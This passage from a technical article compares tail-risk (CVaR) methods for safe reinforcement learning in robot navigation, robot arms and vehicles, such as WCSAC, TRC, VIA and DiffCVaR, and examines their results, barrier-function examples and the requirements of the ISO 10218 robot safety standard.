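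They found such errors in all eleven language models they tested. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast underestimated the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. They then trained systems to make the forecast more accurate. In a simple navigation game with rare traps, this reduced the forecast's squared error on new tasks by a factor of 14, but training the agent to maximise its mean return reduced the error about as much. Both the game and the language tasks are far simpler than driving. The method also needs a training set large enough to contain the rare tasks, so it offers no protection from hazards absent from the data.

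Independent evidence has to come from runs not used in training, with the exact policy that designers will deploy. The program or person recording failures should not rely on the training reward, which may omit the harms the test is meant to find. Simulated runs are useful evidence only to the extent that the simulator matches the road, so a claim about real traffic eventually needs real driving.

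The critic can still help choose the tests. The estimator from Uesato and colleagues uses a predictor to select which starting conditions to try, but calculates the failure rate from the observed outcomes. A tail-trained critic could replace that predictor. The estimate would remain correct on average as long as the critic never completely excluded a starting condition, although a badly mistaken critic could make the test far longer.

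## Tail risk used together with explicit constraints

A critic's prediction of a policy's worst outcomes does not show how often the policy fails, so some designers combine tail risk with explicit constraints. One way is to train the policy under a limit on the CVaR of a safety cost, though Zeng and Dixit limited the CVaR of their walking robot's return instead. The other is to add a layer that checks each action, and changes it if necessary, before it reaches the motors.

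### A limit on the worst tenth of costs

*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) starts with an example of what a limit on average cost allows. A robot makes two decisions per run. Moving gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, staying put gives neither, and the average cost per run must not exceed 1.95. A robot that moves with probability 0.9 at each decision has an average cost of 1.8, which meets the limit, but on 81% of runs it moves twice and has a cost of 2, which is above 1.95.

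Their algorithm, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, adds a safety critic to SAC. One network predicts the mean μ of the future cost and another predicts its variance σ². If costs follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the average of the worst fraction q is

CVaR = μ + kσ, with k = φ(Φ⁻¹(q))/q,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative distribution function. The factor k is 0.80 at q = 0.5 and about 1.75 at q = 0.1, so a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 give a CVaR of 17 for the worst tenth. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit on this estimate.

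They tested the algorithm on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal while avoiding hazardous areas. Each step inside one cost 1, and the limit was 15 per run. The table covers 300 test runs per method:

| Method | Mean cost | Mean cost of the worst tenth | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no limit | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| SAC, limit on the mean cost | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, q = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
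| WCSAC, q = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, q = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

The policy trained with a limit on the mean cost met that limit, but its worst tenth of runs had an average cost of 141.8, more than twice SAC's. Those runs account for nearly all of its mean cost. WCSAC at q = 0.1 kept the average cost of the worst tenth below 15 but had the lowest return of the five. Yang and colleagues trained each method only three times, so one bad training run could explain much of the 141.8.

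These results also show why the Gaussian formula is unreliable for rare and severe costs, which are the main reason to limit the tail. Suppose a tenth of runs have a cost of 142 and the rest have zero cost. The mean is 14.2 and the standard deviation 42.6, so the formula gives a CVaR of 89 at q = 0.1 instead of 142. If 1% of runs have a cost of 1,000 and the rest zero, the formula overestimates CVaR at q = 0.1, giving 185 instead of 100, and underestimates it at q = 0.01, giving 275 instead of 1,000.

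### A trust region on a real robot

If an early policy far exceeds the limit, WCSAC's multiplier can climb so fast that the robot learns to do little except avoid cost. Kim and Oh (2022) observed this and, in *TRC*, replaced the multiplier with a trust region, which limits how far each update can change the policy. Within that region, data from the current policy give an upper bound on the CVaR of the next one. The algorithm chooses the update that should earn the most reward while keeping the bound below the limit. If no update can keep it there, the algorithm reduces the CVaR and ignores the reward.

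The proof of the bound assumes Gaussian costs. The bound also includes a term that grows with the difference between the old and new policies, but the algorithm omits this term because it would make every update tiny. In practice, the bound is therefore only an approximation.

Kim and Oh trained policies in simulation at q = 0.125, then ran each ten times on a real Jackal, a small four-wheeled robot, in a room with obstacles. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) also uses a trust region but limits the mean cost.

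| Method | Runs that ended in a collision | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| TRC | 0 of 10 | 12.5 |
| CPO | 4 of 10 | 3.2 |
| WCSAC | 0 of 10 | −0.6 |

WCSAC avoided collisions but made no progress towards the goal. If TRC and CPO were equally prone to collisions, the chance that all four collisions would happen under CPO would be about 4%, so TRC is probably less prone to them. But TRC's ten runs without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate of 26%.

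The experiment also included a hand-written rule. Kim and Oh did not allow the robot to reverse, because its laser scanner covers only 270 degrees.

### Checking a trained policy by reachability

He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, train a policy under a CVaR limit and then check the finished policy. Their system, VIA, controls a small simulated robot in a ten-metre-square arena with eight cylinders. Each step within 0.5 m of an obstacle adds 1 to the cost, and coming within 0.4 m counts as a collision and ends the run. The CVaR of the cost at q = 0.1 should not exceed 10. The safety critic predicts the quantiles of the cost, so it does not have to assume that the cost is Gaussian. The policy receives a running budget of roughly how much more cost the run can accumulate before it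 is among the worst tenth of runs.

This limit is only loosely connected to collisions. A collision ends the run, so the cost stops rising. A robot that drives straight into a cylinder might spend three steps in the danger zone and have a cost of 3, while one that creeps past safely might have a cost of 20. The worst tenth of runs by cost could then contain no collisions. Kim and Oh avoided this by adding a cost for every step that remained when the robot hit something.

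The multiplier does not quite enforce the stated limit either, because its update compares the limit of 10 with the sum of the VaR and the mean cost instead of with the CVaR. If 5% of runs have a cost of 100 and the rest have a cost of 0, the VaR at q = 0.1 is 0 and the mean is 5. Their sum is within the limit, but the CVaR is 50.

Reachability analysis calculates everything a system could do, given bounds on its inputs. He et al. assume that each of the policy's inputs may be wrong by up to 0.01. A program called POLAR tracks this uncertainty through the network, using polynomials with a bound on their approximation error. This gives a range of speeds and turning rates guaranteed to contain the policy's output. They then simulate the robot's movement until its next decision for all nine combinations of the lowest, middle and highest speed and turning rate. A state passes if the robot stays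 more than 0.4 m from every obstacle in all nine simulations.

For VIA, 99.1% of the states passed. Judging by the computing times in the paper, a run has about 90 states, so nearly one state per run failed on average. Even in runs that ended in a collision, 94.4% of the states passed.

| Method | Limit in training | Collisions | States that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIA | CVaR | 1.7% | 99.1% |
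| RCPO | mean cost | 4.0% | 97.4% |
| WCSAC | CVaR | 12.0% | 95.6% |
| TD7 | none | 12.0% | 95.1% |
| TD3 | none | 15.0% | 98.4% |
| CVaR-CPO | CVaR | 24.0% | 94.1% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | mean cost | 36.0% | 94.3% |

TD3 had no safety limit and collided nearly four times as often as RCPO, yet more of its states passed verification, so the share of verified states is a poor guide to which policy collides least. The table's evidence for CVaR limits is also mixed, because the two other methods that used them collided more than RCPO did. Changing q within VIA gives a fairer comparison. Collisions fell from 12% at q = 0.9 to 10% at q = 0.5 and 1.7% at q = 0.1.

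He and colleagues state that the check does not prove that the moving robot is safe. The mathematical guarantee covers only the range of actions, and only while the input errors stay within the assumed bound. The nine combinations are a sample from that range, and the simulation stops at the next decision, so a state can pass the check when a collision is already unavoidable.

They also ran VIA 500 times on a real Jackal. The collision rate rose from 1.7% to 8.0%, while the share of states that passed the check stayed almost the same, at 99.2%. They take the steady share as evidence that the safety margins held in the real world. A more worrying reading is that the check missed whatever caused the extra collisions. They mention delays between command and movement as one difficulty with the real robot, and the check does not include such delays.

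The method also needs small networks, because the approximation error grows as it passes through the layers. The policy's hidden layers had only 26 units.

### Barrier functions and a braking car

A control barrier function constrains actions while the robot is moving. Designers choose a function h of the robot's state that is zero or positive when the state is safe. The layer then permits only actions for which

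dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The value of h may fall, but it must fall more slowly as it approaches zero. A robot that starts in a safe state and always obeys this condition never leaves the safe states, provided the model of its motion is right.

Suppose a car approaches a stationary lorry at speed v, with a distance d between them, and can brake at b = 5 m/s². A suitable choice is h = d − v²/(2b), the distance that would be left if the car braked fully now. If the car's acceleration is a, then dh/dt = −v − va/b, and the condition becomes

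a ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

At 10 m/s the car needs 10 m to stop. With α = 1 per second, the limits are:

| Distance to the lorry | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | 5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 |
| 15 m | 5 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

If the policy outputs gentle acceleration at 30 m, the layer does not change it. At 15 m, the layer replaces it with the nearest permitted action, which is braking at 2.5 m/s². Full braking satisfies the condition whenever h is zero or more, so this car always has a permitted action. This holds because h includes the stopping distance, as the formula in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does. A simpler choice, such as h = d − 5, could still be positive when the car was already going too fast to stop.

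When other people's movements are uncertain, so is dh/dt. Ahmadi, Xiong and Ames dealt with this in *Risk-Averse Control via CVaR Barrier Functions* (2021), which applies the idea to a two-legged robot. Like Majumdar and Pavone, they object to judging safety on average, so their barrier uses CVaR. In continuous time, the average of dh/dt + αh over the worst fraction q of outcomes must be at least zero. *Safe Control for Nonlinear Systems with Stochastic Uncertainty* describes the discrete-time equivalent, in which the robot must choose an action that keeps the next value of h safe under the risk measure.

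For example, a robot is moving towards a person and has 1 m left before it reaches its minimum distance. The person's speed towards the robot has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s. If α is 1 per second and the distribution is Gaussian, the constraint limits the robot's speed to 1 − 0.2k m/s. The limit is 0.84 m/s at q = 0.5, 0.65 m/s at q = 0.1 and 0.47 m/s at q = 0.01.

### Learning how cautious the barrier should be

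A fixed q can make a robot too cautious in a dense crowd and too bold elsewhere. *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions* (2025) lets the robot pick, at each step, the smallest q that still leaves it a permitted action. In *Reinforcement Learning for Risk Adaptation via Differentiable CVaR Barrier Functions*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2026) train a policy to choose q. In their system, DiffCVaR, the policy proposes a speed and a turning rate, along with a value of q and an extra safety margin for each obstacle. The layer then finds the control closest to the proposed speed and turning rate that satisfies the resulting CVaR constraints.

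The layer is differentiable, so the algorithm can calculate how a small change in q or the margin would have changed the final movement. The policy therefore learns from the actions the robot carried out, which include any corrections by the layer.

The simulated robot had to cross a twelve-metre square among 20 moving obstacles that did not give way. Each obstacle kept to its course with probability 0.6 and veered left or right with probability 0.2 each. Wang and colleagues tested each method on 500 runs:

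| Method | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| DiffCVaR | 97.0% | 2.6% |
| BarrierNet, trained with a layer that ignores randomness | 83.2% | 16.2% |
| Ordinary policy, CVaR layer added after training | 65.0% | 35.0% |
| Ordinary policy, no layer | 58.2% | 41.8% |
| CVaR barrier with fixed q, no learning | 54.6% | 45.4% |
| The 2025 method | 52.0% | 48.0% |

Training a policy with the layer in place helped much more than adding the layer to a finished policy, which helped only a little. With 30 obstacles, the collision rate rose to 7.8% for DiffCVaR and 57.6% for the ordinary policy.

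Another experiment measured the contribution of each part of the system. A policy with the same network design but no safety layer collided on 19.6% of runs, so the network accounts for much of the improvement over the ordinary policy. Adding a safety layer with a fixed level of caution, q, and a fixed safety margin lowered this to 14.4%. Learning only q gave 14.0%, learning only the margin gave 7.6%, and learning both gave 2.6%. Learning q therefore helped mainly when the margin was also learned.

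Wang and colleagues use a formula for CVaR to avoid the slow sampling of the 2025 method, but they report no computing times. They also leave unclear how much the layer adds to travel time. The trip took 6.4 seconds without the layer. With it, a successful trip took 6.9 seconds in the main comparison and 14.4 seconds in the experiment on separate parts, apparently for the same system.

The paper proves that if the total risk allowed at each step is at most β, the probability of staying safe for K steps is at least (1 − β)^K. The tests used β = 0.5 and steps of 0.1 seconds, so the guaranteed probability for a 6.9-second trip is 0.5^69, which is practically zero. The CVaR condition is stricter than the probability limit it implies, but accounting for this under Gaussian motion raises the bound to only about one in five million. Guaranteeing 97% would require a β of about 0.0004. The 97% success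 rate is therefore a test result, with almost no support from the theorem at these settings.

The proof also assumes that the condition holds between steps, that the predicted distribution of obstacle movements is right, and that a permitted action always exists. In the tests, the simulator supplied the true distribution. The layer accounted for only the three nearest obstacles, and when no action met all the constraints, it relaxed them.

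### A robot arm trained without CVaR

Engineers at the South Korean robot maker Neuromeka considered CVaR for an arm that works beside people. In *Learning Fast, Tool-aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) say that CVaR suits rare but critical events. They left it for future work because distributional critics are complicated to implement and the risk settings need tuning. They chose limits on expected costs instead because the training method resembles PPO and is simple to implement and deploy.

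The arm incurs a separate cost when its body hits something, when the tool comes too close to an obstacle, when the hand moves faster than 0.5 m/s, and when a joint exceeds 80% of its speed limit. A gripper has to touch the things it picks up, so an operator or another program can switch off the tool cost.

A safety critic estimates the risk of a future collision on a scale from 0 to 1. When the estimate is below 0.8, a conventional calculation refines the policy's output so that the hand reaches its target precisely. When it is above 0.8, the arm follows the policy directly to avoid a collision.

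In simulation, Lee and colleagues compared the system with artificial potential fields, an older method that treats obstacles as if they repelled the arm. The table gives collision rates over 50 trials:

| Method | Static obstacle | 0.2 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 0% | 6% | 36% |
| Potential field with a learned obstacle model | 4% | 8% | 38% |
| Potential field with exact obstacle positions | 0% | 2% | 18% |

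Giving the older potential-field method exact positions halved its collisions at the highest speed, which suggests that perception errors caused many of them. The learned policy was hardly better than the potential field when both relied on learned perception.

The policy's main advantage is speed. It chooses an action in about 6 milliseconds on average, whereas a planner that optimises the whole path took 468. But safety also depends on the slowest cases, and processing the camera data, which runs in parallel, took up to 72 milliseconds. If the hand and an obstacle approach each other at 0.5 and 0.4 m/s, the gap shrinks by 6.5 cm in that time.

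Lee and colleagues did not train a CVaR version, so their results don't show whether one would have been safer. With collision rates as high as 36%, CVaR at q = 0.1 might not have rewarded a modest improvement.

### Distances and limits that people chose

All of these systems learn how to avoid obstacles, but people decided what counts as danger and how much of it to allow:

| System | Hand-written definitions | Hand-set limits |
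|---|---|---|
| WCSAC | Hazardous areas | Cost of 15 per run; q |
| TRC | Size of hazards; extra cost after a collision; no reversing | Average cost of 0.025 per step; q = 0.125 |
| VIA | Danger at 0.5 m, collision at 0.4 m | Cost of 10 per run; q = 0.1 |
| DiffCVaR | Size of robot and obstacles; reward of −20 for a collision | Total risk of 0.5 per step; three nearest obstacles |
| Neuromeka arm | Tool clearance of 2.5 cm; speed limits | Limit on each cost; switch to the policy at a risk of 0.8 |

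These choices can matter as much as q. If VIA's danger distance were 0.7 m instead of 0.5 m, many harmless trips would get a high cost, and a different set of runs would make up the worst tenth. VIA would also use the same 0.5 m for a toddler as it does for a cylinder.

### What robot safety standards require

The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, was last revised in 2025. Its first part covers the robot. Its second covers the complete installation and now includes earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people. Lee and colleagues cite that guidance for a common arrangement in which scanners slow the arm when someone enters an outer zone and stop it when they enter an inner one.

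The standard requires a risk assessment and safety functions, such as an emergency stop or a monitored speed limit, that meet a stated level of reliability. In the 2011 edition, the usual level allowed less than one dangerous failure per million hours, and no single fault could disable the function. The 2025 edition gives more detailed requirements for individual functions. People working near an unfenced arm need protection such as a limit on the force of any contact, or a minimum distance calculated from the speeds involved and the arm's stopping time.

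A learned objective could not meet these requirements by itself. CVaR describes the outcomes of training runs, while the standard requires specific functions whose failure rate the manufacturer can justify. Testing alone would take about three million hours without a failure to show a rate below one per million hours. A learned policy could still select the arm's movements if a separate safety system could slow or stop the arm.

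### When an explicit layer fails

A layer's protection depends on the accuracy of its model. If the car in the braking example can manage only 4 m/s² on a wet road, it needs 12.5 m to stop from 10 m/s. The layer assumes 5 m/s², so it may not trigger full braking until the lorry is 10 m away, and the car would then hit it at about 16 km/h. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control Barrier Function using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Chriat and Sun, 2023) points to a similar problem with perception: errors in use may follow a different distribution from the one the designers assumed. The paper's barrier allows for such shifts, but designers still have to decide how large a shift to allow for.

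Allowing for more error makes the robot more cautious, and too much caution can leave it with no permitted action. Liu and Belta (2025), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safe Control of Nonlinear Systems*, treat these as two central difficulties of such methods. In the earlier example of a robot and a person, suppose the robot is only 0.3 m outside its minimum distance. At q = 0.01, it must back away at 0.23 m/s from someone who is, on average, standing still. If a second person stands equally close behind it, the robot must back away from both, and no speed satisfies both constraints. At q = 0.5, it could stay where it was. Wang and colleagues attribute the high collision rates of the barrier methods without learning to situations with no permitted action.

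Sometimes no action is safe under any setting. If a lorry pulls out 5 m ahead of the car, the barrier condition requires braking at 7.5 m/s², which the car cannot do. A layer that relaxes its constraints will brake as hard as possible, and the car will hit the lorry at about 25 km/h. Swerving into a hedge might do less harm, but the layer measures how far the car violates the constraint, not how badly anyone is hurt.

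Tail-risk training could help here, because a milder crash raises the CVaR even if the policy cannot avoid crashing. The policy would need training in such situations, control over the action when the layer has no safe option, and a reward that depends on how severe a crash is. DiffCVaR's reward does not meet this last condition, since it is −20 for every collision, whatever the speed.
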